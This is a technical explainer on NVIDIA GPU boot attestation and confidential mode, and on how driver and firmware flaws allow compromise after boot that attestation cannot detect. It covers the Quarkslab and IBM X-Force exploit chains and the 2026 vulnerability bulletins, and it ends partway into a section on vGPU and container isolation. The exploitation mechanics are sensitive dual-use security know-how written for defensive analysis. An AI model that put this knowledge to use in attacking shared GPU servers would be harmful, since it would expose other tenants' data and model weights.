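# Post-boot exploitation of GPU drivers, firmware microcontrollers and shared GPU memory

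## What boot attestation says about an accelerator

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a processor that carries out thousands of calculations in parallel, and most large AI models train and run on GPUs in data centres. Recent data-centre GPUs, especially NVIDIA's, can prove when they start that they are genuine and that they have loaded firmware (the low-level software that operates the chip) approved by the manufacturer. The proof is an attestation, a signed report that contains the device's identity and measurements of the firmware it loaded. A measurement is a cryptographic hash of code or configuration, taken when the chip loads it. The hash is a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit changes. The verifier is whoever checks the report and decides whether to rely on the device.

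Boot attestation proves which chip started and which firmware it started with. If an attacker later breaks into the driver, the running firmware or the chip's memory, the report remains valid, so it can't be used to detect the attack. This matters when a GPU passes the check in the morning and, that afternoon, a hospital is about to send patient records to it on a cloud company's machine, or an inspector wants to know whether the chip still respects a limit that its owner would like to remove.

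### From the application down to memory

An application that uses a GPU runs mostly on the CPU, the computer's ordinary processor, and sends the GPU a program to run on its cores when it has a big calculation to do. Programmers call such a program a kernel, but "GPU program" is clearer because the core of the operating system is also called a kernel. On NVIDIA hardware, the application reaches the GPU through CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, whose libraries have no more rights than the application itself.

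The kernel-mode driver is the part of the GPU driver that runs inside the operating system kernel and manages the GPU's memory and work. Every application that uses the GPU must be able to send requests to this driver, and code in the kernel has complete power over the machine, so a mistake in the driver can let an ordinary user gain administrator privileges.

The GPU also has firmware processors, which are small, run the vendor's signed code and are not programmed by applications. The GPU System Processor (GSP) has the widest duties. It initialises the chip and manages its resources, which the driver used to do on the CPU. NVIDIA's *GSP Firmware*, a chapter of the documentation that ships with the Linux driver, gives speed as the reason for the move and notes that the GSP's firmware files come with the driver. NVIDIA's note accompanying its contribution of those files to Linux, quoted in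 Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git*, described the driver as split between a CPU portion and a GSP portion. "The driver" can therefore mean either of two programs on two processors, which matters a good deal for what the attestation report covers. Two other firmware processors that come up constantly are the Foundation Security Processor (FSP), which starts before the others, and SEC2, a security processor that checks and decrypts incoming data and commands and wipes memory.

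The last component is the GPU's own memory, which is 80 GB on a typical H100, NVIDIA's data-centre GPU of the Hopper generation. GPU programs use virtual addresses, which page tables stored in memory translate into physical ones. A program can reach only the pages that its tables list, so the separation between two users of one GPU depends on these tables. Anyone who can write to the tables can add any page to them.

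### How an H100 starts

NVIDIA publishes overviews of this start-up process but no specification. When a developer asked on NVIDIA's forum what SEC2 and the chip's copy engines do, the company replied, "we do not document these further" (*About CE and SEC2*). Much of the detail therefore comes from outsiders. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a study from IBM Research and Ohio State University, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) added logging to the open-source parts of the driver, intercepted its traffic with the chip, and compared the results with NVIDIA's patents. They could observe the driver's side of each exchange but had to infer what happens inside the chip.

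The principle is secure boot, a start-up sequence in which each stage runs only if its signature is valid. A forum answer, which Gu and colleagues attribute to an NVIDIA engineer, gives the order as an external root of trust (if the board has one), then FSP, then GSP, then SEC2. It appears in the thread *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically the same thing?* Step by step:

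1. The external root of trust, a separate Microchip microcontroller that owns the board's flash memory, starts first and authenticates the FSP's firmware.
2. The FSP begins from code in read-only memory inside the GPU, which nobody can change after manufacture. That code authenticates the same firmware a second time.
3. The kernel-mode driver, on the CPU, unpacks two images from its own package: a small loader (the GSP "First Mutable Code") and the main GSP firmware (the "Resource Manager"). It puts both in ordinary system memory and sends the FSP a message with the loader's address, hash, public key and signature.
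4. The FSP copies the loader into the chip, verifies the signature and lets the loader run.
5. The loader sets aside GPU memory, copies in the main firmware, verifies that too, and starts it on the GSP.
6. The GSP starts SEC2. This last handover happens entirely inside the chip, and Gu and colleagues could not observe it.

The images are in unprotected memory at step 3, where a hostile host could alter them. The design allows this because the chip copies the images and verifies its own copy.

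Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, written for developers of a new open-source driver, matches this account from the driver's side. It also explains how the sequence became simpler. On the earlier Ampere generation, the driver had to take the main firmware through several stages on SEC2, whereas on Hopper and its successor Blackwell it sends the FSP one message and waits. The sources differ slightly on Blackwell. The Linux pages give it the same FSP-only path as Hopper, but Gu and colleagues found driver code suggesting that SEC2 can start the GSP there.

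NVIDIA's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) makes the stronger claim that the GPU will "always run only authenticated and uncorrupted firmware". It bases this on secure boot and on hardware that prevents any change to the firmware between loading and the next reset. That protection concerns the firmware's code, but firmware also works on data that changes constantly, such as driver messages, lists of memory regions and saved return addresses. An attacker who can corrupt that data through a bug can make authentic firmware act on their behalf without changing any of the measured code.

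### Keys, records and manifests

An attestation report is only as trustworthy as the key that signs it. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a secret, the Device Identity Key, into fuses on each chip and issues a certificate for it. The chip signs reports with a second key pair, the Attestation Key. According to Gu and colleagues, it derives this pair from the fused secret and measurements of its firmware, and signs a certificate for it with the Device Identity Key. If different code is loaded at the measured stage, the chip derives a different key. But the derivation happens at boot, so if an attacker takes over firmware that is already running, the compromised GPU keeps its key and certificate.

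It is hard to establish which processor does the signing because the sources disagree. NVIDIA's patents assign attestation to SEC2 and give it sole access to the Device Identity Key, a conference talk by the company assigned attestation to the FSP, and the forum answer on the boot order places the signer in a partition of the GSP. The certificates that Gu and colleagues extracted fit the GSP's read-only boot code. They argue that the choice between FSP and SEC2 makes no difference to security, since both lie inside the trusted boundary. That is right for a customer who judges the design as a whole, but the difference can matter to a reader of vulnerability notices, because a flaw in the processor that can use the signing key might allow false reports, while a flaw in a neighbouring processor might not.

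The report contains 64 records. Each has a field for the measurement specification, a size and a hash of some component or configuration. Another block gives the versions of the driver and of the VBIOS, the firmware in the board's flash memory. The chip keeps the hashes in registers that firmware can extend but not overwrite. Extending a register hashes the new value together with the old one, so a later stage can't erase what an earlier stage recorded. The measurements cover firmware and selected security-relevant registers. Measuring every register and all of memory would take in a huge amount of constantly changing state, for which NVIDIA couldn't publish expected values.

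To interpret the hashes, a verifier needs the vendor's signed list of expected measurements for each firmware or driver version, known as a reference manifest. NVIDIA calls it a Reference Integrity Manifest (RIM) and publishes separate ones for the VBIOS and the driver. An Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) wiki page shows how anyone can query NVIDIA's service for identifiers, such as the one for driver 535.104.05 on the H100's chip.

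In outline, the verifier first sends the GPU a random number, or nonce, which the chip includes in the signed report so that an old report can't be passed off as new. The verifier then collects a chain of five certificates, from the Attestation Key's up to NVIDIA's root. The root certificate comes through the driver, which could supply a false one if compromised, so the verifier uses its own copy. It checks with an NVIDIA online service whether any certificate in the chain is no longer valid; if so, NVIDIA advises customers to stop using the device. The verifier then checks the signature on the report, downloads the two manifests, checks their signatures, and compares the records with the expected values one at a time. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, the list of results that its verification software returns, also includes whether secure boot was on and whether debugging was off.

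A match means that the chip measured what NVIDIA expected it to measure. Outsiders can't easily tell what that was, because the manifests label their entries by number and NVIDIA publishes no key. NVIDIA's documentation calls the values in the report "runtime measurements" to distinguish them from the "golden" values in the manifest, not to mean that the chip keeps inspecting its own firmware as it runs. The firmware can add some records after boot, such as security events and policy changes, but it can record only events that it recognises, and an attacker who exploits an unknown flaw does not normally trigger one.

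### Confidential mode

A cloud customer usually works in a virtual machine, a software-defined computer with its own operating system that shares physical hardware with others. The host's hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machines, can normally read all their memory. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, which are features of server CPUs, prevent this by encrypting a virtual machine's memory and denying the host access to it. NVIDIA's confidential mode extends this protection to the GPU. The GPU and the protected virtual machine encrypt the traffic between them and block the host's access.

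An administrator switches the mode on with a setting that takes effect at the next reset. The driver inside the protected virtual machine then agrees a master secret with the GSP, and both sides derive all their working keys from it. On an H100, Gu and colleagues counted six of these keys for the GSP, six for SEC2, and 32 for the copy engines that move data in bulk. According to the white paper, attestation comes at the end of this preparation, and CUDA programs can run only after it succeeds.

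At the same time, the GPU closes the window through which the host normally reads and sets its control registers. Gu and colleagues tested this on an H100 by scanning the entire 16 MB window in four-byte steps from the host, as an attacker would. With confidential mode off, 7.94% of the reads returned a value. With the mode on, 99.78% returned zero, but 1,042 locations (0.02%) still returned a value. Nobody outside NVIDIA knows what most of those locations do, and the researchers ask the company to explain them.

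The encryption also has gaps. Gu and colleagues found that the contents of commands between the driver and the GSP are encrypted, but the bookkeeping around them, such as the counters that mark the next message in the queue, is unencrypted in memory that the host can read and write. A hostile host could watch the pattern of commands and might be able to reorder, repeat or drop some of them, though it couldn't forge one. They found similar exposure in the signals that report the end of a memory wipe. They reported these problems to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the bookkeeping as well. The gaps show that a GPU with a perfect attestation report can leak information about its work by design, without a bug in the usual sense, though they don't break the mode outright.

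The GPU computes on unencrypted data in its on-package memory and protects that data with access rules. Engines that work on protected memory cannot write outside it unless they encrypt what they write. According to the white paper, confidential mode also assigns whole GPUs, up to eight, to one virtual machine at a time. In the eight-GPU arrangement on Hopper, traffic between the GPUs is unencrypted; Blackwell encrypts it.

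### What the report leaves out

The GPU's report covers less than a customer might assume, and the attestation of the protected virtual machine fills only part of the gap.

| Component | In the GPU's report? | In the virtual machine's attestation? |
|---|---|---|
| VBIOS and the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU | Yes | The files, if they are part of the measured image |
| Fuses and confidential-mode settings | Yes | No |
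| Kernel-mode driver on the CPU | No | Only if the measurement extends to it |
| GPU programs that applications load later | No | Only files already in the measured image |
| Contents of GPU memory, including page tables | No | No |

In the driver row, the "driver" manifest describes the part of the driver that runs on the GSP, not the kernel module. In the forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer reports loading a modified NVIDIA kernel module and finding that verification against the driver manifest still passed. The reply explains that the GPU signs measurements of its VBIOS, its fuses and the firmware that the driver loads onto it, and adds that "NVIDIA Attestation does not check the kernel driver directly".

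This matters most in confidential mode, because the CPU-side driver negotiates the master secret with the GPU. A tampered driver would hold every key in the session, and the GPU's report would still show nothing wrong.

The virtual machine's own attestation has to compensate for this. On an Intel system, that attestation is a TDX quote, a signed statement of what the protected virtual machine contained at launch. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a remote party checks this quote together with the GPU's report. Intel describes two independent verifiers, its own Trust Authority service for the virtual machine and NVIDIA's remote service for the GPU, so someone has to check that both results concern the same machine. One way, used by the system in *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel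 TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026), is to embed the GPU's report in a field of the TDX quote, under a single signature. That system repeats the process about every 72 minutes.

Whether the quote covers the driver depends on how the operator built the virtual machine. The forum reply says only that the firmware files in the image are "presumably" measured. The developer who asked concluded that the driver needs a mechanism such as IMA, which makes Linux hash files as it loads them, or dm-verity, which checks each block read from disk against a tree of known hashes. A customer who verifies only the GPU's report has not checked the driver that controls it. Even a complete check would not detect an attacker who exploits a bug in a correctly measured driver after launch, because the exploit changes none of the hashes. The check also relies on CPU features that have had security flaws. Gu and colleagues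 cite twelve security studies of SEV-SNP and TDX published since 2022, and fixing the flaws they describe requires firmware and microcode updates.

The report omits GPU programs because, in confidential mode, they start only after the check, and an application can load new ones at any time. A customer who wrote the programs may not mind, but an inspector would, because the report doesn't show whether the chip ran a permitted workload or a forbidden one. The report also omits memory, because its contents change continuously. This leaves out the page tables, which must be correct for any separation between users to hold.

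Attestation evidence can also be out of date. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), the standard architecture for remote attestation, warns that a device's state might change immediately after it produces its evidence, and that the device may sign values it generated long before, such as boot measurements. A nonce proves that the signature is new, but not that the device measured anything again, as *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Certificate Management Protocols* (Tschofenig, Brockhaus and colleagues, 2026) explains. A second request may therefore return the same hashes under a new signature.

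The attestation report supports the claims that a system is authentic and that its firmware was unmodified when it loaded. NVIDIA's overview goes too far when it also describes attestation as independent confirmation that systems are "operating as intended", because that is a claim about behaviour, which no hash of a file can establish.

### Four losses

Post-boot compromise is a loss of confidentiality, integrity or control that occurs after the chip has taken its boot measurements and leaves the measured files unchanged. It can take four forms, and a flaw may cause one without the others.

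An attacker may read another user's prompts, a model's weights, or data left over from an earlier calculation. The GPU keeps working normally, so its owner may never notice. An attacker may alter results, for example by changing a model's weights in memory so that it gives worse or wrong answers. This requires write access or some way of disturbing memory from outside, and a small change can also go unnoticed.

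Gaining control of the chip is a larger step. It means running code, or steering existing code, with the powers of the kernel-mode driver or a firmware processor. Whoever controls the GSP manages the GPU's memory and work, so they can probably read and alter most of what is on it. They could also switch off any limit the firmware enforces, which is the loss an inspector would care about most.

The last form is the ability to falsify future reports, which also undermines detection of all the others. An attacker who can use the Attestation Key could sign whatever measurements the verifier expects. One who extracts the Device Identity Key could certify new signing keys in that chip's name, and a reset or firmware update would not help because the key is in the fuses. Controlling the chip doesn't guarantee this ability, which depends on whether the compromised processor can reach the keys. The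 disagreement over which processor signs therefore has practical consequences.

### Four attackers

The severity of a flaw depends on what access the attacker needs. A co-tenant is an unprivileged user who runs code on the same GPU as someone else. How much the two share depends on how the operator divides the GPU. Wang and Oswald (2024) compare NVIDIA's methods in their survey *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems*. Multi-Process Service runs several applications on one GPU at once but does not properly separate their address spaces, which in their view makes it unsuitable for customers who do not trust each other. Virtual GPU software (vGPU) gives each virtual machine its own address space, and Multi-Instance GPU divides the cores, memory and cache into partitions. Because confidential mode assigns whole GPUs to one virtual machine, a user in another virtual machine cannot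 be a co-tenant there, but two users of the same virtual machine can.

An administrator inside a virtual machine has full rights over its operating system, often just from renting the machine. They can replace the driver with a modified one and send the GPU's firmware requests that no normal driver would send. This could harm the host, the other virtual machines and whoever gets the GPU next.

Confidential mode is designed to protect against a malicious host operator, who controls the hypervisor and everything beneath it. NVIDIA's threat model, as Gu and colleagues describe it, assumes the operator can intercept and change traffic between CPU and GPU, flash the VBIOS, use the server's separate management controller, and detach a GPU or move it from one virtual machine to another. The model excludes denial of service, since a host can always cut the power. It also excludes sophisticated physical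 attacks, such as opening the chip's package to probe its wiring, which are difficult and likely to destroy the chip.

The inspector's opponent is the owner-attacker, an owner or operator of the chip who has administrator rights and physical access and wants to defeat a control on it. Confidential mode protects a virtual machine from its host. Gu and colleagues point out that the virtual machine holds the full privileges needed to configure the GPU, and so belongs to the trusted computing base, meaning all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security claim to hold. An owner-attacker runs both the host and the virtual machine, so the encrypted link connects the attacker's software to the attacker's GPU and does not help the inspector. The inspector has to rely on what the owner cannot easily rewrite: the fused key, the read-only boot code, the signature checks, and firmware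 that must withstand hostile input for as long as the chip is running.

Public notices of flaws use CVE numbers and CVSS scores. A CVE number, from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures catalogue, identifies one publicly disclosed flaw by year and serial number. A CVSS score, from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, rates the flaw's severity from 0 to 10 based on factors such as the access an attacker needs and the harm that can follow.

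## Flaws in GPU kernel drivers

The GPU's report leaves out the kernel-mode driver on the CPU, which is also the part of the system that ordinary programs can most easily attack. Applications reach the driver through device files, special files that pass it requests called ioctls on Linux. According to the French security company Quarkslab, NVIDIA's Linux driver accepts most ioctls from users without special rights. NVIDIA meant them for its own libraries, but other programs can send them too. NVIDIA also publishes the header files that define their format, so a researcher or an attacker can send requests that its libraries never would.

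A program can ask the GPU driver to allocate GPU memory, share that memory with another program, or map it into an address space, which means changing the GPU's page tables. For each request, the driver has to work out whose memory it is, whether the program may have it and who else is still using it, often while requests from other programs are in progress. The driver is written mostly in C, which leaves nearly all of this bookkeeping to the programmer. Because the driver is part of the kernel, a mistake that would crash a single application elsewhere can expose the whole machine.

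Isolating an application doesn't remove the exposure, because code that uses the GPU needs the device files. A container packages an application with its files but shares the host's kernel, and the platform that starts the container normally provides the device files. According to the abstract of a talk at SCALE (2026), a Linux conference in California, GPU drivers are about as complex as the Linux kernel but far less closely examined.

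### The recurring kinds of mistake

Most disclosed driver flaws fall into a few classes, and most of these are errors in handling memory.

A use after free occurs when code keeps using memory it has already freed, which may by then have been assigned to another purpose. A double free occurs when code frees the same memory twice, after which the system may assign it to two purposes at once.

An integer overflow occurs when a number grows too large for the space that holds it and wraps round to a small one, as a car's odometer does after 999,999. If the driver uses that number as the size of a buffer, it sets aside too little memory. It may then write past the end of the buffer into neighbouring data, which is called an out-of-bounds write. *CVE-2023-0199*, a 2023 entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), records an out-of-bounds write in the kernel-mode layer of NVIDIA's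 Windows and Linux drivers.

In a race condition, two operations overlap in an order the programmer didn't expect, as when two clerks each see one seat left on a flight and both sell it. In a common form, "time of check to time of use", an attacker changes a value after the driver checks it but before the driver uses it. Races often lead to other kinds of bugs. For example, the public vulnerability catalogue GCVE (2025) describes a flaw in NVIDIA's Windows driver, CVE-2025-23281, that may let an unprivileged user who wins a race trigger a use after free.

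Such errors in kernel memory are useful to attackers because that memory holds the operating system's own records, including which user each program runs as. An attacker who can write there can change their own program's user to the administrator. This leaves the driver file on disk unchanged, so every measurement of the file also stays the same.

### Two demonstrations from 2025

Quarkslab found its two bugs by probing how NVIDIA's open-source kernel modules manage memory. NVIDIA first published these modules in 2022 and has recommended them for consumer and server hardware since 2024.

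The first bug, CVE-2025-23300, is a missing check for an empty pointer. The driver can allocate memory that belongs to no particular GPU, which leaves the field that should point to a GPU empty. When a program asked to map such memory into the address space that the CPU and GPU share, the driver followed the empty pointer. This error, called a null pointer dereference, normally just crashes the kernel thread handling the request.

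The second bug, CVE-2025-23280, makes the crash more serious. At the start of many operations, the driver writes a small record on the thread's stack, its temporary working memory, and adds the record's address to a global list. It removes the address when the operation ends. If the thread crashes in between, as the first bug can make it do, Linux frees the stack but the address stays on the list, and the next operation that consults the list uses freed memory.

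Quarkslab used an unprivileged program to gain read and write access to kernel memory, and used that to become root. The test machine was a ThinkPad laptop with an NVIDIA T550 GPU, running Ubuntu and driver 570.86.15. The published exploit would be poorly suited to attacking a busy training server. Quarkslab expects it to fail most of the time under constant heavy load, and it leaves most of the NVIDIA driver unusable. It also relied on the laptop's camera driver, which a server would rarely have. But these limits are specific to the exploit, and the flawed code was in the driver package that Ubuntu labels for servers.

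NVIDIA shipped fixes on 9 October 2025, just under four months after Quarkslab's report. One adds the missing check. The other introduces a safer way to store the record, but Quarkslab found it in use in only one function. Quarkslab warned that the rest of the driver might still be vulnerable to the same use-after-free if someone found another way to crash a thread at the right moment, though it had not tested this.

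Customers could learn little from NVIDIA's descriptions about how the two bugs combined. *NVIDIA Product Security*, an unofficial mirror of the company's bulletin data, includes an entry from that bulletin matching the first bug, a null pointer dereference caused by "allocating a specific memory resource". The entry lists denial of service as the only consequence. That is accurate for the bug alone, but an administrator who postponed the update because a crash seemed tolerable would have misjudged the risk.

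The second demonstration targeted serverless GPU computing, in which customers submit containers and the cloud company decides which machine runs them, so containers from different customers may share a host. In *CUDA de Grâce*, a talk at the Hexacon security conference, Palmiotti and Lovejoy (2025) of IBM's X-Force Offensive Research team showed how an attacker could use a flaw in NVIDIA's kernel driver to escape from a container and take over the host. Containers share the host's kernel, so an attacker who controls it can reach every container on the machine. The talk's abstract includes attacks on other tenants among the results. A machine-written review published with the abstract names a live Microsoft Azure environment as the target, but it should carry less weight than the abstract, which names no provider.

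The flaw appears to be CVE-2025-23282, for which NVIDIA credited both researchers, according to *CVE-2025-23282* by the cloud security company Wiz. It is a double free that an attacker triggers by winning a race condition. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, scores it 7.0 in *CVE-2025-23282* (2025). Local flaws that give an ordinary user complete control usually score 7.8, and this one scores lower because the race is hard to win. Palmiotti and Lovejoy's result suggests that this difficulty gives customers little protection, since an attacker with a rented container may be able to keep trying. NVIDIA fixed the flaw in the same October release, in versions 580.95.05, 570.195.03 and 535.274.02 of the Linux driver for consumer cards, with similar updates for data-centre products.

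### NVIDIA's bulletins in 2026

NVIDIA's bulletin of 28 January included a crash bug in a Windows audio driver and a use-after-free in its virtualisation software, the Virtual GPU Manager. Dell's *DSA-2026-015* (2026) lists three flaws from the bulletin that affect Dell PCs: CVE-2025-33217, CVE-2025-33218 and CVE-2025-33237. Dell released the corrected driver for one of its gaming laptops on 12 March.

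The May bulletin was more serious for data centres. Its worst flaw, CVE-2026-24187, is a use-after-free in the Linux driver that may let an attacker run code and gain privileges. NVIDIA scored it 8.8. AhnLab's *NVIDIA Product Security Update Advisory (CVE-2026-24187)* lists affected software including the data-centre driver, the drivers that run inside virtual machines, and the Virtual GPU Manager on the host.

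NVIDIA appears to think the flaw can cause damage beyond the component that contains it, because it scored the flaw 8.8. In version 3 of the scoring system, a flaw that needs local access can score at most 8.4 if the damage stays within that component. NVIDIA hasn't explained how the damage would spread, so an outsider can't tell which boundary it had in mind.

Two other flaws in the May bulletin scored 7.8. One, described in MITRE's *CVE-2026-24190*, lets a user gain improper access to GPU resources through the kernel-mode layer on Windows and Linux. The other, CVE-2026-24191, is a time-of-check race. Another race, CVE-2026-24198, may expose sensitive memory but requires an attacker who already has elevated rights, according to Cybersecurity Help's *SB2026051922* (2026). ASCII's *NVIDIAのGPUドライバーに脆弱性 最新版へアップデートを* lists 595.71.05, 580.159.03 and 535.309.01 as the corrected versions for data-centre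 GPUs on Linux.

Every flaw in the May bulletin needs local access, and readers disagreed about how serious that made them. Cybersecurity Help rated all of them "low". In a post on NVIDIA's forum, *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)*, an operator of GPU servers for a financial company asked whether patching was necessary, since the servers were on a network with no outside connection. OSG (2026), which supports shared computing for research institutions in the United States, rated the bulletin "high" and told its sites to patch multi-user systems and machines that run code from outside first.

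OSG's advice fits GPUs better. "Local" means the attacker must already be able to run a program on the machine, which every customer of a shared GPU server can do. The closed network protects the financial company from strangers, but its own staff, and any program they bring in, can still send requests to the driver.

On 30 September NVIDIA published a far longer list. Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026) reports 114 flaws, 98 of them in the display driver, of which 63 are rated high and 35 medium. The affected components include firmware and the kernel-mode layers of the Windows and Linux drivers. Among the flaws are use after free, integer overflow, out-of-bounds reads and writes, null pointer errors, faulty access control, and type confusion, in which code treats one kind of data as another. Not all of them affect a Linux server. HardverFokusz.hu's *Kritikus Nvidia-frissítés érkezett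 régebbi GPU-khoz* (2026) lists version 615.71.09 among the corrected Linux drivers. According to Günsch's *Sicherheitsprobleme*, the only flaw rated critical is in the Virtual GPU Manager, not the display driver.

### AMD's driver and the GPUs in phones

There is no public record of NVIDIA's data-centre driver being exploited in real attacks. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) marked exploitation as "none" for both IBM's flaw (CIRCL, *CVE-2025-23282 (GCVE-0-2025-23282)*, 2025) and the GPU-resources flaw from the May bulletin (CIRCL, *CVE-2026-24190 (GCVE-0-2026-24190)*, 2026), but judged that exploiting either one would give an attacker total control.

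On phones, by contrast, attackers have repeatedly exploited the drivers for Arm's Mali and Qualcomm's Adreno GPUs to take control of the phone from an ordinary app. Every app that draws on the screen can reach the GPU driver, and phone owners install apps from many sources.

| GPU | Flaw and year of disclosure | Cause | Real attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm Mali | CVE-2023-4211 (2023) | Use after free in the driver's memory operations | Signs of limited, targeted use |
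| Arm Mali | CVE-2024-4610 (2024) | Use after free in the driver's memory operations | Yes |
| Qualcomm Adreno | CVE-2025-21479, CVE-2025-21480 (2025) | The GPU ran commands that the app had no authority to issue | Signs of limited, targeted use |
| Qualcomm Adreno | CVE-2025-27038 (2025) | Use after free reachable through the Chrome browser | Signs of limited, targeted use |
| Imagination PowerVR | CVE-2021-39815 (2022) | The GPU could go on using a memory page that the driver had allowed the system to free | No public report |
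| AMD data-centre driver | CVE-2024-41011 (2024) | A program could map more of the chip's control registers than intended | No public report |

Google's researchers reported both the 2023 Mali flaw and the signs of attacks on Adreno. The vendors usually write "limited, targeted" to describe attacks on a few chosen people, typically with commercial spyware.

AMD's flaw is the most relevant to data-centre accelerators. The open-source driver for its Instinct GPUs ships as part of Linux. It lets a program map a 4-kilobyte page of the chip's control registers to flush a buffer between the CPU and the GPU. Some servers, mainly ones with Arm or IBM processors, manage memory in larger pages. On those machines the driver mapped a whole large page, which exposed the neighbouring registers as well. Linux developers fixed the flaw by refusing the mapping wherever pages are larger than 4 kilobytes. The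 flaw involved no memory corruption, so a tool that searches for use-after-free bugs would have missed it.

The phone flaws are in other companies' code and don't transfer to an H100. But the H100's driver has the same basic design as the phone drivers, in which an untrusted program sends complicated requests about shared memory to code with full kernel privileges. Skilled attackers have found this design worth attacking on phones to get one person's messages, and on a cloud server the same kind of attack could expose a company's model weights.

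### Controlling the host and controlling the GPU

Reports of driver flaws usually end with "full system compromise", meaning control of the host computer. For an AI accelerator, that leaves open whether the attacker also controls what the GPU computes or what it reports about itself.

In ordinary operation, an attacker who controls the host has much of the control over the GPU's computation. The data and the model pass through the host's memory unencrypted on their way to the GPU. An attacker in the kernel can copy them there, replace the GPU program before the application submits it, or instruct the driver to rearrange the GPU's page tables. They don't need to defeat any protection on the chip, because the chip takes its work from the driver.

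An attacker who controls the GPU's memory can read and falsify other users' calculations but may still be unable to reach the host, because the IOMMU, hardware that limits which parts of main memory a device may access, can block the GPU. University of Toronto Mississauga's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability* describes how GPUBreach, an attack that flips bits in GPU memory, first gained control of that memory and then needed additional weaknesses in the driver to take over the computer.

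The driver supplies the GPU's everyday readings, such as memory use, utilisation and the list of running programs, and the chip doesn't sign them for a remote reader. An attacker in the kernel can make them show anything, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to check a chip's workload from its utilisation figures. The attestation report is safer because the chip signs it with a key that the driver never holds. A compromised driver can withhold the report or, if nothing ties the report to a particular machine, pass on a genuine one from a different GPU, but it cannot alter the contents. The report would therefore still pass a verifier's check after any of the driver attacks above, even though the everyday readings could be false.

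### When the driver is inside the protected virtual machine

Confidential mode moves the driver into the customer's protected virtual machine, so an attacker who exploits the driver gains control of that virtual machine's kernel, not the host's. This is a clear improvement for the cloud company. A repeat of the IBM attack would end inside the virtual machine of the customer who owned the container, which would hold no other customers' containers unless that customer had let them in.

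The driver matters more to the customer than before, because it holds the session keys and every program in the protected virtual machine handles its data unencrypted. Somebody who exploits the driver gets the keys and the data, and both attestations stay valid. The encryption keeps out the host, but this attacker starts inside the virtual machine and can send correctly encrypted commands, which the GPU accepts.

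An outsider can get that starting point if a service runs code that its users submit, if several teams share one protected virtual machine, or if an application has a flaw that lets an attacker run a small program. Each case recreates the situation on an ordinary shared server, at a smaller scale.

All the flaws described here require a program running on the same machine as the driver. In confidential mode, however, the host is also an adversary, and it can write to some of the memory that the driver reads, including the counters that Gu and colleagues found unencrypted in the message queues. A driver for ordinary servers has no reason to distrust these values. If a malicious host could use them to trigger a memory error, it would need no program inside the virtual machine, which would be a more serious failure of confidential mode than a repeat of Quarkslab's attack.

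An owner-attacker gains little from the privilege escalation these bugs allow, because they can already replace the driver with their own. The exception is a machine that an inspector has locked down, for instance by allowing only measured software in a virtual machine that the owner can use but not administer. On such a machine, a flaw like CVE-2025-23280 would give the owner back the powers the inspector had removed, and the measurements would still be correct.

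### What the number of bugs measures

NVIDIA fixed nine flaws in its October 2025 bulletin, according to heise's *Malicious code gaps in Nvidia GPU drivers closed*. It fixed 114 in its September 2026 bulletin. The increase is more likely due to more people or better tools looking for flaws, because the code can hardly have become twelve times worse in a year.

The number of known bugs closely tracks how much attention the code gets. On its acknowledgements page, NVIDIA credits university researchers, entrants in bug competitions and its own offensive security team, which found at least eight flaws with consecutive CVE numbers. Open code also draws more searchers, because they can read it without first reverse-engineering the compiled file. Quarkslab's bugs were in modules that NVIDIA had opened. The firmware on the GPU remains closed, so a short list of known firmware flaws is weak evidence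 that the firmware is sound.

AMD's and NVIDIA's driver flaws are also counted under different rules. Since February 2024, the Linux kernel's maintainers have assigned a CVE number to almost any bug fix that might affect security. This rule covers AMD's driver, which is part of Linux, whereas NVIDIA decides for itself which bugs in its driver to announce. Any difference between the two totals would therefore mostly reflect the counting rules. Counts can differ even for a single bulletin. TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack* counted 14 flaws in the May release, while Cybersecurity Help counted 15.

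For these reasons, a high count doesn't show that a driver is unusually bad. But they don't help somebody who wants to rely on the driver, because scrutiny only finds flaws that already exist. Except for any that recent releases introduced, the 98 driver flaws that NVIDIA announced in September were already there in the summer, in drivers that correctly built virtual machines had measured and that verifiers had accepted. If closer examination explains the jump, earlier drivers were less secure than their short bulletins implied. A security team would want to see many capable people search for a long time and find fewer and fewer flaws, but the counts in NVIDIA's 2026 bulletins have risen.

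One working exploit is enough to show that an attacker can take control of a driver that was correctly measured for attestation, and teams at Quarkslab and IBM each produced one in 2025.

Open-source kernel modules attract researchers, but they also help attackers. Version 615.71.09, one of the drivers that HardverFokusz.hu lists as fixed, came out on 9 September, according to Linux Adictos' *NVIDIA 615.71.09*, an article about improvements for games. NVIDIA published its security bulletin three weeks later. In the meantime, anyone could have compared the new modules with the old ones to look for the fixes, while most administrators had no particular reason to update.

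## Flaws in virtual GPU and container software

Besides the kernel-mode driver, an attacker on a shared server can target the software that cloud companies use to divide a GPU among customers and to put each customer in a container or virtual machine. This software also has high privileges on the host, and the GPU's report doesn't cover any of it.

### What separates the customers

| Arrangement | What keeps customers apart | What they still share |
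|---|---|---|
| Time slicing | Separate page tables, which the driver maintains | Operating system, driver, and the whole chip in turn |
| Multi-Process Service | Very little | Operating system, driver and one GPU context |
| Multi-Instance GPU | Hardware that gives each partition its own cores, cache and memory | The driver, if the customers are in containers, and any part of the chip that NVIDIA did not divide |
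| vGPU | Hypervisor, Virtual GPU Manager and separate page tables | The manager, the host's driver, and the cores in turn |
| Container | The host's operating system kernel | That kernel and its GPU driver |
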